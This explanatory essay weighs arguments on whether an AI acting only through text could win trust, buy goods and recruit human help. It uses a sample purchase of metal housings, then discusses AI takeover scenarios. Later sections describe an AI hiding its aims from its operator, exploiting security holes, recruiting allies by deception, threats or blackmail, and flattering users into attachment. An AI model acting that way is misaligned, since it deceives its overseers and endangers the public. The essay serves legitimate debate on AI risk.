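# Can an AI That Acts Only Through Text Gain Trust, Make Deals and Influence People?

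## What the question is, shown through one purchase

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. It usually deals with people through a text channel, meaning any way of acting on them by written messages alone. Much human influence and trade seems to depend on things that are hard to put in a message, such as long acquaintance, an honest-looking face or a position of authority. Writers on the risks of AI therefore disagree about how much a very intelligent system could get people to do if it could only write to them.

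The limits view is that an AI without a body, relationships or a recognised role can get people to do far less than its intelligence suggests. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued for this view in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, May 2023). The workaround view is that a capable AI could use text and human helpers to learn, simulate, buy or borrow what it lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an entry on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

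Both views are easier to judge using an ordinary purchase than a scenario about the end of the world. Suppose an agent has an email account and a budget, and has to buy 2,000 custom metal housings (the boxes that protect electronics) from a manufacturer it has never dealt with. At each stage it needs one or more of four things: information, trust, a role and physical presence. Trust has to run both ways between buyer and seller. A role is a socially or legally recognised position, such as buyer, director or tenant, that entitles its holder to do certain things. Physical presence, which the agent needs at some stages, means having a person where the goods are who can see and handle them.

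### The stages of the order

Finding a manufacturer and getting a price require little besides information. Xometry's *Manufacturing on Demand*, the front page of an online marketplace for made-to-order parts, advertises 5,000 suppliers and quotes "in seconds". For a sheet-metal part, the buyer uploads a design file and Xometry's software returns a price. Nobody has to like the buyer or believe anything about it. The agent is worse off than a human buyer only where the useful facts are unpublished, such as which workshop is behind on its orders and which one does careless work in December, because buyers tend to learn these from other buyers.

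Being a stranger first becomes a disadvantage at the credit check. Manufacturers who know a customer will often ship first and bill later. Polycase's *Ordering Enclosure FAQs*, from a maker of electronics enclosures, says that a customer who wants 30 days to pay must be a business in the United States or Canada and supply three trade references. Polycase also looks at the customer's business credit reports. The check therefore depends on both trust and role. An agent acting on its own account is not a business, and writing well will not get it three firms willing to vouch for it. An agent that buys for an established company has all of this on its first day, because the references belong to the company. A person who founded a firm last week would also fail the check, so part of the AI's apparent disadvantage comes from being new.

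Newcomers can get round a lack of trust by paying first. Protocase, another enclosure maker, asks for prepayment on both first and repeat orders, and gives 30 days' credit only to customers whose application it approves. The US Export-Import Bank's *Export Payments* describes the same pattern in American domestic trade, where customers with good credit usually pay after delivery and cash in advance is common for the rest. Prepayment can therefore replace trust, but it can't replace everything a role provides. Protocase also asks buyers for a federal tax number so that their orders clear customs promptly.

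Next, the agent has to settle the terms. Polycase states that it gives no discounts beyond the volume prices on its website, so a refusal from its sales staff is final. When a sales manager at a smaller workshop writes "we can't do that price," the refusal may also be final, or the manager may be waiting for the buyer to offer a larger order or a later delivery date. An experienced buyer senses which it is. The agent also needs to know, and it can't find out from a price list.

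Then one side has to pay or deliver first. The US International Trade Administration writes in *Methods of Payment* that to the exporter a sale is "a gift until payment is received", and to the importer a payment is "a donation until the goods are received". Its advice is about foreign trade, where buyer and seller are often strangers at a distance, as the agent and the seller are here. *Exporting 101* (2022), from Virginia's economic development agency, VEDP, counts partial payments as a form of cash in advance, which it recommends when a new customer has a weak credit or operating history. So the agent will probably pay a deposit, and from then on the agent has to trust the seller.

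Banks and escrow firms sell services that reduce this problem. Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank commits to paying the exporter once the exporter presents documents showing that it has met the agreed terms. The International Trade Administration suggests using one when the seller can find out little about the buyer but is satisfied with the buyer's bank. This suits an unknown agent, but the buyer must first establish credit with that bank, so the agent (or the firm behind it) has to convince a banker instead of a manufacturer.

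Quality control starts with the production drawings, which Polycase's engineers make from the customer's design and the customer must approve before Polycase makes any parts. An agent can handle this stage through a web account, but the next stage requires a physical test. The electronics distributor DigiKey's *Custom Enclosure Configurator* describes a process in which the manufacturer sends a sample within two weeks of the drawing's approval and starts production once the customer has approved the sample. Someone has to put a circuit board into that sample and see whether the lid closes. Even a clever agent needs this test because, as Lee pointed out in a discussion of rocket design in Understanding AI, a simulated part will behave differently from the real one if the supplier gives inaccurate specifications. The agent can ask a colleague to do the test or pay an inspector. Either would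 be an intermediary, a person or firm that acts in the world on someone else's instructions, knowingly or not. The agent must then trust the inspector's report as well.

Finally, suppose that 300 of the housings arrive with their mounting holes two millimetres out of place. Trade Finance Global's *Methods of payment in international trade finance* warns that a buyer who pays in advance may receive substandard goods when the seller already has the money. The agent has to find out whether the drawing or the machine was wrong, which requires someone to measure the housings on site. It also needs the seller to believe the photographs and, if the seller refuses to put things right, someone entitled to bring a claim. Many firms settle such disputes without lawyers because both sides expect further business, an arrangement known as a relational contract. On a first order, the agent can only promise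 that more orders will follow.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The buyer who senses that a "no" is an opening has what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His standard example is riding a bicycle, and his social one is reading a face. People recognise other people's moods every day but can only vaguely name the signs they go by.

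Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person focuses on a whole, such as a mood or a ride, while relying on many small clues to it. This works only while their attention stays on the whole. A pianist who starts watching his own fingers may have to stop playing.

Having the rule in words may not help either. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider at speed *v* with an angle of imbalance *a* should steer towards the lean along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*. Nobody learns to cycle by memorising this. Medical students don't learn to read lung X-rays from a teacher's description alone either; they have to discover from many examples what the teacher could not put into words.

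This claim is weaker than it first appears. Polanyi allowed that research might uncover how cyclists keep their balance. His point was that they could ride before anyone had found out. Tacit knowledge in this sense is knowledge that people use but do not, or cannot, fully put into words. Someone who sees enough examples may be able to learn some of it. How much of it leaves usable traces in writing depends on the kind of tacit knowledge.

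The seller's "no" resembles taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which an Iranian taxi driver may say "be my guest" at the end of a ride and expect the passenger to insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 450 role-play scenarios, about 70% of which called for taarof. Three groups of eleven people responded to a sample of 30. When the scenario called for taarof, native Persian speakers gave a fitting reply 81.8% of the time and non-Iranians 42.3%. The models, prompted in English, did so 34% to 42% of the time. They scored 76% to 93% when the scenario called for plain speech, so their usual mistake was to take the words at face value.

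The models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The human results are less dated. The non-Iranians had bodies and a lifetime of face-to-face contact, but they lacked exposure to this particular set of customs and did about as badly as the models. The native speakers showed their skill in a written survey. The models also improved when Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave them the same scenarios in Persian, in one case from 36.6% to 68.6%, which suggests that they had learned more of the custom than their English answers showed.

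### Bodies and bandwidth

Embodiment means having a physical body. In one sense, every AI has one. The philosopher Mihály Héder argues in *Knowing your robot* that any actual system sits somewhere, weighs something and consumes energy, and that people go wrong when they confuse the machine with an abstract model of it. A manufacturer of housings cares about a narrower sense of embodiment, which is having a body that can walk round the workshop and that the owner can meet. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the word in roughly this narrower sense in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a future system that has no physical embodiment beyond a computer screen, yet can order materials, give directions to humans and control existing robots or laboratory equipment.

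Bandwidth is how much information a means of communication carries in a given time, including tone, expression and gesture. Polanyi describes how the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice called Gold, and recognised Gold only when they showed him a film of Gold walking about. A written description would have carried less than the photographs, since most descriptions of a person also fit many other people. Because the agent that buys housings communicates only through text, it sees less of the sales manager than a visitor would, and the sales manager sees less of the agent.

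### Three claims that need separating

The limits view bundles together three claims about an AI that acts through text. Lee has made all of them, at different moments.

The first is that the AI cannot know what people know tacitly. Replying to readers of Understanding AI, Lee wrote that important information is scattered in small pieces across an organisation or an industry, and that workers could not put some of it into words if they tried. He added that a company's staff are likely to become suspicious of a stranger who sends them oddly specific questions. Héder disputes the more philosophical claim that machines cannot have tacit knowledge at all.

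Another claim is that the AI cannot send the signals people respond to. In the same exchange, Lee ranked face-to-face conversation above the telephone for persuasion, and the telephone above text.

The remaining claim is that an AI cannot hold the kind of position that people defer to. In another reply to readers of Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars that wanted to build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He argued that it could not just hire a workforce and start building robot factories, because a large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive.

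Within a single order, one claim can be true while another is false. An agent might read the sales manager's "no" correctly but fail to reassure an owner who likes to look a new customer in the eye. It might win over the owner but have no company in whose name to apply for credit. The remedies also differ. More training data might supply the missing knowledge, and a convincing voice or video might supply the signals, but neither would make the agent a director of a company. For that, it needs a person or firm to lend it a position. Evidence that AI writes persuasively therefore doesn't affect the claim about positions, and a law that bars AI from owning a company doesn't show that AI misreads people.

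In one passage of his original article, Lee argues that people trust old friends over strangers and people like themselves over others, that conversation in person persuades better than calls or emails, and that an AI would have no friends or family. Only the claim about conversation is about signals. Friendship depends largely on shared history, which a human buyer writing to a new supplier also lacks. A fair test of the limits view compares the agent with that buyer to find what further disadvantage comes from being an AI.

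### Why the answer bears on catastrophe

In many scenarios in which an AI seizes power, it starts as software, with no factories, laboratories or robots of its own, and has to get people to act for it. Lee regards this as the weak point in the argument for AI doom. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI, he takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and accepts that nobody can reliably give it good goals. But he doubts that intelligence would give it power over the physical world, because a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

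In the 2023 article, he draws a comparison with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard could not build one alone. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the project that followed took six years and tens of thousands of workers. When the bombs were ready, President Truman decided how to use them.

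Others argue that an AI could get the help it needs. According to Understanding AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom credits a superintelligent AI with a "social manipulation superpower". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expects such a system to have learned manipulation from people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists payment, blackmail, trickery and simply asking as ways to get assistance, and suggests that a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory might be enough. If these views are right, the absence of robots offers little protection. Lee's view implies that such plans would stall, or at least slow down, when the AI has to talk somebody into something.

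An order for housings is a much easier case than these. The seller profits, there is nothing to hide, and the deal takes only weeks. Lee thinks a hostile AI would need co-conspirators who work for months or years and keep it secret from their friends and families. If an agent could not manage the housings order, that would be strong evidence for the limits view. Managing it easily would be weaker evidence against that view. How much weaker depends on whether a hostile AI's helpers would have to know what they were helping with. A machinist can make 2,000 metal boxes without asking what will go inside them. Lee argues that this stops working at scale because workers in an arms factory would figure out what they were building, and some of them would report it.

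## The case that an AI working through text is at a serious disadvantage

Timothy B. Lee's shortest statement of the limits view is a reply to a reader of Understanding AI who had compared superintelligence to a wizard's magic. Lee agreed, and wrote that people who expect an AI to have a "persuasiveness superpower" misunderstand how persuasion works. Combined with points that Lee and other sceptics make elsewhere, the reply gives this argument:

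1. An AI without a body needs people to act for it in the physical world. For a large project it needs many of them, for months or years.
2. People are "most persuadable when talking to people they trust".
3. Talking face to face persuades better than a phone call, and a phone call persuades better than text.
4. An AI "starts off with no friends" and can't meet anybody.
5. Authorities want to meet whoever is in charge of a large project, and organisations notice strangers who ask odd questions.
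6. Greater intelligence does not supply the missing friends, presence or position.

Conclusion: an AI that acts through text is "at a huge disadvantage" in getting people to help it, however intelligent it is.

If the sixth premise were false, a clever enough AI could think its way round the other five, so a lot depends on it.

Most of the premises are empirical. Researchers can measure whether people help friends more readily than strangers, and how much a phone call adds to an email. Whether an AI needs people to do physical work for it depends on how many capable robots exist. Lee wrote in Understanding AI in 2023 that robots might do a large share of physical work within a few decades, which might make a takeover more plausible. An AI without a body can't, by definition, attend a meeting in person, but one that starts without friends could make some later. The premise about intelligence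 is partly conceptual because it depends on what "intelligence" means.

### Friends, strangers and the telephone

In the 2023 article, Lee accepts that an AI writing to strangers might trick some gullible people into sending it money or sharing confidential information, but denies that it could inspire lasting loyalty in many people. When a reader of Understanding AI asked what would stop an AI from persuading people with useful knowledge to share it, Lee answered that it could persuade them, just not "that much faster than a human would".

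One copy of an agent might win over a workshop owner no faster than a human buyer does, but a thousand copies could write to a thousand workshops on the same afternoon. Lee argues that organisations would notice this. Employees of a single workshop may well compare notes if the agent emails five of them to ask about its backlog, but that is less plausible across a thousand workshops whose staff never speak to each other.

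A better defence is that the people receiving these messages will have software too. Another reader pointed out that online platforms already have to filter spam and scams, and that any AI would compete for attention with many others trying to persuade people. Lee made a related point about takeovers when reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI. He expects a contest between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best one. In the housings order, the sales manager may have a program that reads the agent's emails first and flags anything suspicious.

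Lee cites no experiments for the ranking of face to face, telephone and text, although psychologists have run some. Even if the order is right, it compares ways of communicating, not the skill of the communicator. An excellent letter could still persuade better than a mediocre sales visit. The ranking also supports the limits view less than it seems to, because an AI need not be restricted to text. In the 2023 article, Lee expects rogue AI to use voice cloning in phishing attacks, which would let it use the telephone too. A reader of Understanding AI doubted that people would believe even a very realistic video personality if they knew it wasn't human, but that doubt doesn't apply when people don't know.

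A text channel also limits what the agent can notice about other people. *Buyer beware*, an essay on AI shopping agents, describes a boss whose cheery compliments made the essay's author anxious. The boss was in fact looking for a way to get rid of the author, who still can't say what gave the boss away. An AI shopper reading a transcript would have found only the compliments. This is one person's memory of a correct hunch, and people forget their wrong ones. But it illustrates how hard it is for the agent to judge whether the sales manager's "no problem at all" about a delivery date is sincere. A human buyer with the same email would also find it hard, unless they had met the manager before.

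### The factory and the planning office

Lee's factory example concerns a much bigger project than buying housings. Lee was responding to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that AIs could develop enough weapons to overpower civilisation. In a reply to readers of Understanding AI, Lee added the equivalent of a million workers to the imaginary AI's trillion dollars and asked what it would do with them.

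If the AI builds a large factory openly, it has to get the permit, meet the chief executive and deal with the suspicious workforce. On a deserted Pacific island, it would first have to build a port and an airport. That might take years, and the US government would probably still notice the deliveries. The AI could instead pay people to set up small secret workshops all over the world. Lee grants that this might produce a lot of small arms, but thinks a global war requires heavy equipment, which has to be made at larger sites.

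These are good reasons to think that nobody can build a private army unnoticed, but they have little to do with text. Lee concludes that governments would notice and stop any non-state actor who tried it, "superintelligent or otherwise". A well-connected human billionaire would fail too. The only obstacle specific to an AI is attending the meeting in person, and a hired chief executive could do that.

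However, having to hire a chief executive does matter, because that person has to tell the planners what the factory is for and may ask the AI first. A rule that only a person can hold a certain position gives at least one person the chance to refuse.

Some gatekeepers are also hard to persuade by any means. A reader of Understanding AI joked that anyone who expects an AI to convince local planning authorities must think planners respond very well to rational argument. Another wondered whether an AI would have to spend a decade fighting the planning and licensing system for its electricity supply, as human data centre developers do. If an official has to follow a fixed procedure, a brilliant application may move no faster than a competent one. This limits what intelligence can achieve, for human applicants as well as AIs.

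Delay is a weaker obstacle than prevention, and Lee debated the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2026 on whether it would be enough.

### Accomplices who mislead the planner

Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that an AI would still face problems after finding helpers, because a planner who acts through other people depends on what they choose to do and report. His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and needed to know who in Ukraine would collaborate and who would fight. Informants reported to spies, who reported to senior officers, and at each level people passed on what the next one wanted to hear. Putin was so far from events that he was unlikely to discover this until it was too late.

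Elkus takes the word "friction" for such troubles from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for everything that goes wrong between a plan and its execution. He complains that in stories about AI takeover "it is only human beings that encounter friction." Human weaknesses such as greed and vanity always help the machine in these stories, but in life they also get in its way. Elkus imagines an AI that tries to conquer people by cheating them and is itself cheated by hucksters. Uber and Lyft drivers have banded together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Much of the data an AI might use to study people is bogus, because fake users produce fake clicks for fake businesses.

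An agent ordering housings can face a small version of Putin's problem. The machinist tells the foreman that the job is nearly done, the foreman tells the sales manager that it is on schedule, and the sales manager writes to the agent that the goods will ship on Friday. Nobody has told a large lie, but a buyer who could walk through the workshop would see that the metal was still in flat sheets.

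The example shows less about AI than Elkus suggests, though. Putin had a body, an office, the power to punish people and long acquaintance with the men around him. If he still couldn't get honest reports, a lack of these things can't have been the cause. The same goes for another of Elkus's examples, the failure of American public health agencies to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Both cases show that it is hard for anyone to direct large numbers of people, but not that it is harder for a planner who only writes. Friction would also slow down the officials trying to catch a hostile AI, because their own informants may be lazy or mistaken. Elkus accepts that his objections don't "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios.

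Lee makes a more theoretical version of the point from Yudkowsky and Soares's own premises. They argue that engineers can't foresee what a trained AI will want, just as nobody, however clever, could have foreseen the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. In Understanding AI, Lee replies that elections, battles and cultures are unpredictable in the same way. If some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, a superintelligent AI can't predict them either, so it can't steer a whole electorate by working out in advance how everybody will react.

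One answer is that control requires less foresight than Lee assumes. A reader of Understanding AI quoted the blogger Gwern on fusion reactors, where the plasma is chaotic and would dissipate in milliseconds if left alone. Control systems hold it together by reacting quickly, without predicting it far ahead. An agent that reads every reply within seconds and adjusts its next message could also manage with poor forecasts. But a reactor's instruments measure the plasma directly, whereas an agent working through text mostly learns about its helpers from what they write to it. Fast reactions are of limited use when those reports are wrong, so this answer weakens Lee's point about prediction more than Elkus's point about misleading accomplices.

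### Dreyfus on trust and presence

Lee treats the link between presence and trust as a fact about people. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus offered an explanation for it in *On the Internet* (2001; second edition 2009). He accepted that some kinds of trust need no contact, such as relying on the postman to deliver letters. Dreyfus was interested in the trust that somebody will look after another person's interests even when doing so harms their own. He thought that people build this trust by being vulnerable to each other. When two people share a room, each knows that the other could hurt or humiliate them, and sees that it doesn't happen. Dreyfus suspected that this trust ultimately draws on the security that babies feel in their caregivers' arms.

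Much of the housings order needs only the kind of trust people place in a postman. A supplier that has checked a buyer's credit doesn't need to believe the buyer cares about it. Goodwill matters more if the mounting holes are in the wrong place and the owner must decide whether to keep two machinists late on a Friday to fix a fault that may have been in the customer's drawing. It matters most to the co-conspirators in Lee's argument, who would risk prison for the AI. Dreyfus's argument therefore supports the limits view most strongly for the large, secret projects that Lee worries about, and hardly at all for routine trade.

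Dreyfus's account can be read as a definition of trust or as a prediction. Under the definition, nobody can trust an AI in the full sense, but people might still do dangerous favours for an AI they trusted in some lesser way. The prediction is that people who have never met will rarely do each other such favours. Only the prediction would protect anyone, and his reflections don't provide the evidence it needs.

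An agent can also be vulnerable without a body. When it pays a deposit, the workshop could keep the money and send nothing. If the housings arrive, the agent has learned something about the workshop by taking a risk and coming to no harm. This is close to the process Dreyfus described, with money at stake instead of bodily safety. The process works less well when the workshop has to trust the agent, because an owner who has been cheated may want somebody to be angry with or to sue, and an agent acting on its own account has no face and is not a legal person.

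### Why knowing that tall candidates win doesn't help a short one

Some sources of influence have nothing to do with knowledge or reasoning. If voters prefer tall candidates, a short candidate can't gain that advantage by studying the preference. Likewise, an AI might know exactly why people trust other human beings and still not get that trust, because it isn't human. The central idea of the sixth premise, that an agent's effectiveness depends on what it is and has as well as on how well it thinks, is correct.

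In his review for Understanding AI, Lee extends his point about Szilard to Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, who also helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining significant political power. He also argues that Donald Trump's wealth and fame did at least as much for his career as raw intelligence. According to the 2023 article in Understanding AI, a modern human dropped by a time machine near a Neanderthal tribe 100,000 years ago would be unlikely to end up ruling it, and even an expert on modern weapons would starve or be killed before making a gun.

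The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He writes that someone's persistent questions showed him he was more or less defining intelligence as power. By that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel points out that "the physicists are not running the world" and suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height.

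Some defenders of the workaround view define superintelligence as the ability to outdo humans at everything, including manipulation. They have then assumed that the AI can manipulate people, and they still need to explain how a system that is good at science would acquire that skill. But sceptics can make the opposite mistake and assume that an AI would be good at science but lack social skills. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's skills and drives.

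The comparison with powerful humans also has a statistical weakness, because humans differ in intelligence only within a limited range. A weak link between intelligence and power within that range is poor evidence of how much power a system far outside it could gain. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall and they differ in other ways, but a player four metres tall could still have an advantage.

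Most of the advantages on these lists can grow, as wealth and fame do, while height is fixed. An AI could also look for a human to speak for it, much as a political party whose leader is too short can choose a taller one. Napoleon and Genghis Khan commanded loyalty partly through personal presence and a record of victories, and a hired spokesman might have some of the same presence. But the AI would then depend on keeping the spokesman's loyalty. Some advisers without a title have directed the people who held one, and some of those advisers lost everything when the title-holder stopped listening.

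### The problem of remote workers

The limits view is weakest when its premises apply equally to humans. A reader of Understanding AI objected to Lee that they could earn money at many remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities they would never visit. Lee replied with the factory example and didn't dispute that this was possible.

Remote workers get things done every day in places where they have no friends and communicate only in writing, so those conditions alone aren't enough to stop someone. Defenders of the limits view can respond in two ways.

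People who think text is a serious disadvantage can argue that a remote worker often has things the AI lacks, such as a legal name, a bank account, former employers who will give a reference, and a body that can turn up in court. But these come mostly from the worker's role and history, so much of the AI's disadvantage would come from lacking them rather than from working through text. The argument also applies only to an AI acting on its own account, not to one buying for an established company.

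Or they can agree with Lee that the disadvantage becomes serious only when a project is very large or has to stay secret for a long time. This is reasonable, but it makes the persuasion premises less important, because people with plenty of friends don't build secret armies any more than freelancers who have never met their clients do.

Other readers questioned whether the AI would need loyalty at all. One of them observed that workers in an Amazon warehouse already take items off shelves and pack them at a machine's direction. An AI that had taken over the warehouse's software could send whatever it liked wherever it liked, without the workers feeling connected to it or even knowing it was there. Lee called the example interesting but said he had trouble seeing how an AI could get from there to taking over the world. That is a fair doubt about takeovers, but the example still counts against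 the idea that people act only for those they know and trust, since many people follow instructions on a screen because it is their job.

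## The case that text, money and human helpers are enough

Every day people earn a living, hire others and run businesses from a keyboard, and defenders of the workaround view start from that fact. Different writers have argued for different parts of the case. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. An AI with internet access can do whatever a human can do when working remotely from a computer.
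2. Remote workers can earn money, and money buys the help of people who have bodies and recognised positions.
3. Many helpers don't need to trust their employer, or know who it is or what the work is for.
4. Social skill is a pattern of behaviour, and an AI can learn it as it learns other skills.
5. An AI can run many copies of itself and approach many people at once.
6. A dangerous plan may need only a few helpers, so it hardly matters if most people would refuse.

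Conclusion: a capable AI can get the human help it needs without a body, old friends or a position of its own.

Several of these premises offer alternative routes. An AI that can pay an inspector, for example, doesn't also have to charm one. This makes the argument hard to refute, because blocking one route leaves the others open. But readers can easily overrate it, because a defender can answer each objection by switching routes without ever showing that any single route works from start to finish.

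### What a remote worker can do

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with direct internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from their computer. They think people who picture the AI as trapped inside a computer haven't imagined it being even as resourceful as they themselves would be in its place. Amodei fears that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could take over the world. He calls its lack of a body the best possible counterargument, but answers that people already do plenty of things on behalf of others they have never met.

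Lee's factory example was a response to Holden Karnofsky's prediction about AI-made weapons. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that a customer can usually rent computing time from Amazon without turning up in person. He adds that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and pay from a bank account or in cryptocurrency.

The comparison is sound for skills, but a remote worker also has an identity, a history and legal standing. An agent can borrow these from whoever employs it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary on a site where AI agents hire people, describes the hiring agent as usually working for a company or a developer. But an employer can read the agent's email, ask what the housings are for and close the account. That doesn't matter for an honest purchase, but a hostile AI would have to hide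 its purpose from the company or manage without one. Karnofsky thinks hiding is possible, and suggests on Cold Takes that AIs might find security holes in a company's servers and appear to be working hard on profitable projects.

### Paying people to be there

According to the workaround view, an AI can pay a stranger to do physical jobs such as testing the sample housing. RentAHuman, a marketplace for this kind of work, has existed since February 2026. AI agents can use it to post tasks, choose workers and place the payment in escrow. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and, according to JURIST, later claimed more than 776,000.

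Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on the site on 20 February. About a third were posted through channels built for software, although a person may have been behind some of those. The median price was $25 per worker. Nearly all the tasks, including every one posted through the software channels, labelled the poster as human. Workers therefore had no reliable way of telling whether they were applying to a person or a program, but they still submitted tens of thousands of applications.

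Very little hiring followed. Mehta and Deshkumar calculate that posters had filled only 0.8% of the available places. One of them applied for a small social media task, did it, sent proof and heard nothing more. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. More than nine in ten tasks could be done remotely, even though the site advertises people's physical presence.

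These figures come from the site's first two weeks, when any marketplace has little activity. Since then the company has told the start-up investor Y Combinator that agents are using the site for live deployments, including an AI-managed laundromat. Even the early figures support the claim that many people will work for an employer they can't see, but they are much weaker evidence that the work gets done. Workers who have done a few jobs without being paid will become wary of the next agent, including one that would pay.

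The AI also needs money. Karnofsky expects AIs to earn it through research and financial trading. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design to an internet forum. Nakamoto is good evidence that someone can make a fortune without appearing in person. But the example was chosen because it succeeded, and many other people have posted designs to internet forums without becoming rich.

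### Yudkowsky's order by email

The best-known example of how little help an AI might need comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*. In this scenario, an AI gets access to the internet and emails an order to one of the many firms that make a certain kind of material to customers' designs. The firm ships the goods, and the AI bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to do a simple job with them by hand. The product of that job needs no further human help and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a very intelligent system would do at least this well. He published an early version in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

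This argument is quite strong on the question of intermediaries. Like the workshop that makes the housings, the firm has a design, a delivery address and a payment. The helper at the other end has an odd job to do. Neither has to like the AI, keep a secret for it or stay loyal for months, so Lee's doubts about finding co-conspirators don't apply. The firm could still stop the plan by checking who its customers are and what they are ordering, and the helper could ask questions or botch the job.

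The plan needs little human help only because it assumes the AI can design something new that works the first time and then carries on unaided. *Contra EY*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes this assumption. It argues that inventing a radically new technology takes a lot of trial and error, and that an AI would have to rely on "imperfect human hands" for every experiment. Even making an ordinary pencil involves tens of millions of people, from loggers to graphite miners. Taking over a factory wouldn't solve the problem, because even highly automated factories make a specific set of products and need people to bring in materials, adjust the machines and finish the goods. If the AI persuaded the owner to cooperate, it would still have to wait for the new tooling.

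The post concludes from this that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers. That number is much weaker than the argument behind it, because it is based on human inventions such as the aeroplane, which by the post's count took 27 years to go from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass production. One commenter on *Contra EY* objected that some of these inventions were slow because nobody was pushing hard for them, and that making a handful of pencils is far easier than building the whole pencil industry. A plan that needs only one small batch of something might not need most of the supply chain.

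*Contra EY* accepts that people would help the AI. In its forecast, the AI spends decades persuading humanity to let it run the supply chains and then kills everyone. It differs from Yudkowsky on how much help the AI needs and for how long.

### Social skill as something an AI can learn

Lee doubts that intelligence brings social skills with it. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) says that people imagine AIs as nerdy humans, brilliant with technology and hopeless with people, but that there is no reason to expect this. Persuasion is still a skill, even if it is a different one from proving theorems. Some "charming sociopaths" win friends and followers without normal human emotions, so an AI might do the same.

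The example of the sociopath suggests that someone can signal warmth without feeling it. But a sociopath also has a face, a voice and years of practice on people who react in front of them, so the example doesn't answer other objections. The FAQ's other example is Hitler, whose skill as an orator helped him take over much of a continent. He spoke to crowds and led a party, so his success is poor evidence of what he could have done by letter.

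Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example, because it involves an AI and text. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model known for flattering its users, large numbers of them demanded it back. This surprised some of OpenAI's researchers, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The model had flattered people by reflex, without trying to recruit supporters, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smart AI could do if it tried.

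This is a problem for Lee's premise that an AI starts with no friends. A widely used chatbot may have millions of people who feel attached to it, and it gained them without meeting anyone. But asking a company to restore a product takes almost no effort or risk. Few of those users would have risked prison for it, and we can't tell from the protest how many. They were also attached to a model that agreed with them, and it might have lost some of their affection by asking for something difficult.

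Karnofsky worries more about this kind of attachment than about clever arguments. In a July 2025 interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he was very worried about AI companions, which might be well placed to gain human allies. But he wasn't convinced that an AI could persuade strangers of anything it wanted.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

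In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He sets aside why they would want to. He assumes only that AIs can do roughly the same intellectual work as humans, that they coordinate with one another, and that training one costs far more than running it.

The numbers come from assumptions that Karnofsky bases on a report by Ajeya Cotra. Training the first such AI takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use it to run about 300 million copies for a year, which is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The inputs are rough, but a large error wouldn't change the conclusion,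 since there would still be three million copies if each needed a hundred times as much computing power.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should be worried about them, and so about AIs without bodies too. Humans could switch off the AIs' servers, so the AIs might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment after a takeover. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because the AIs' headquarters would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it hard to detect the danger.

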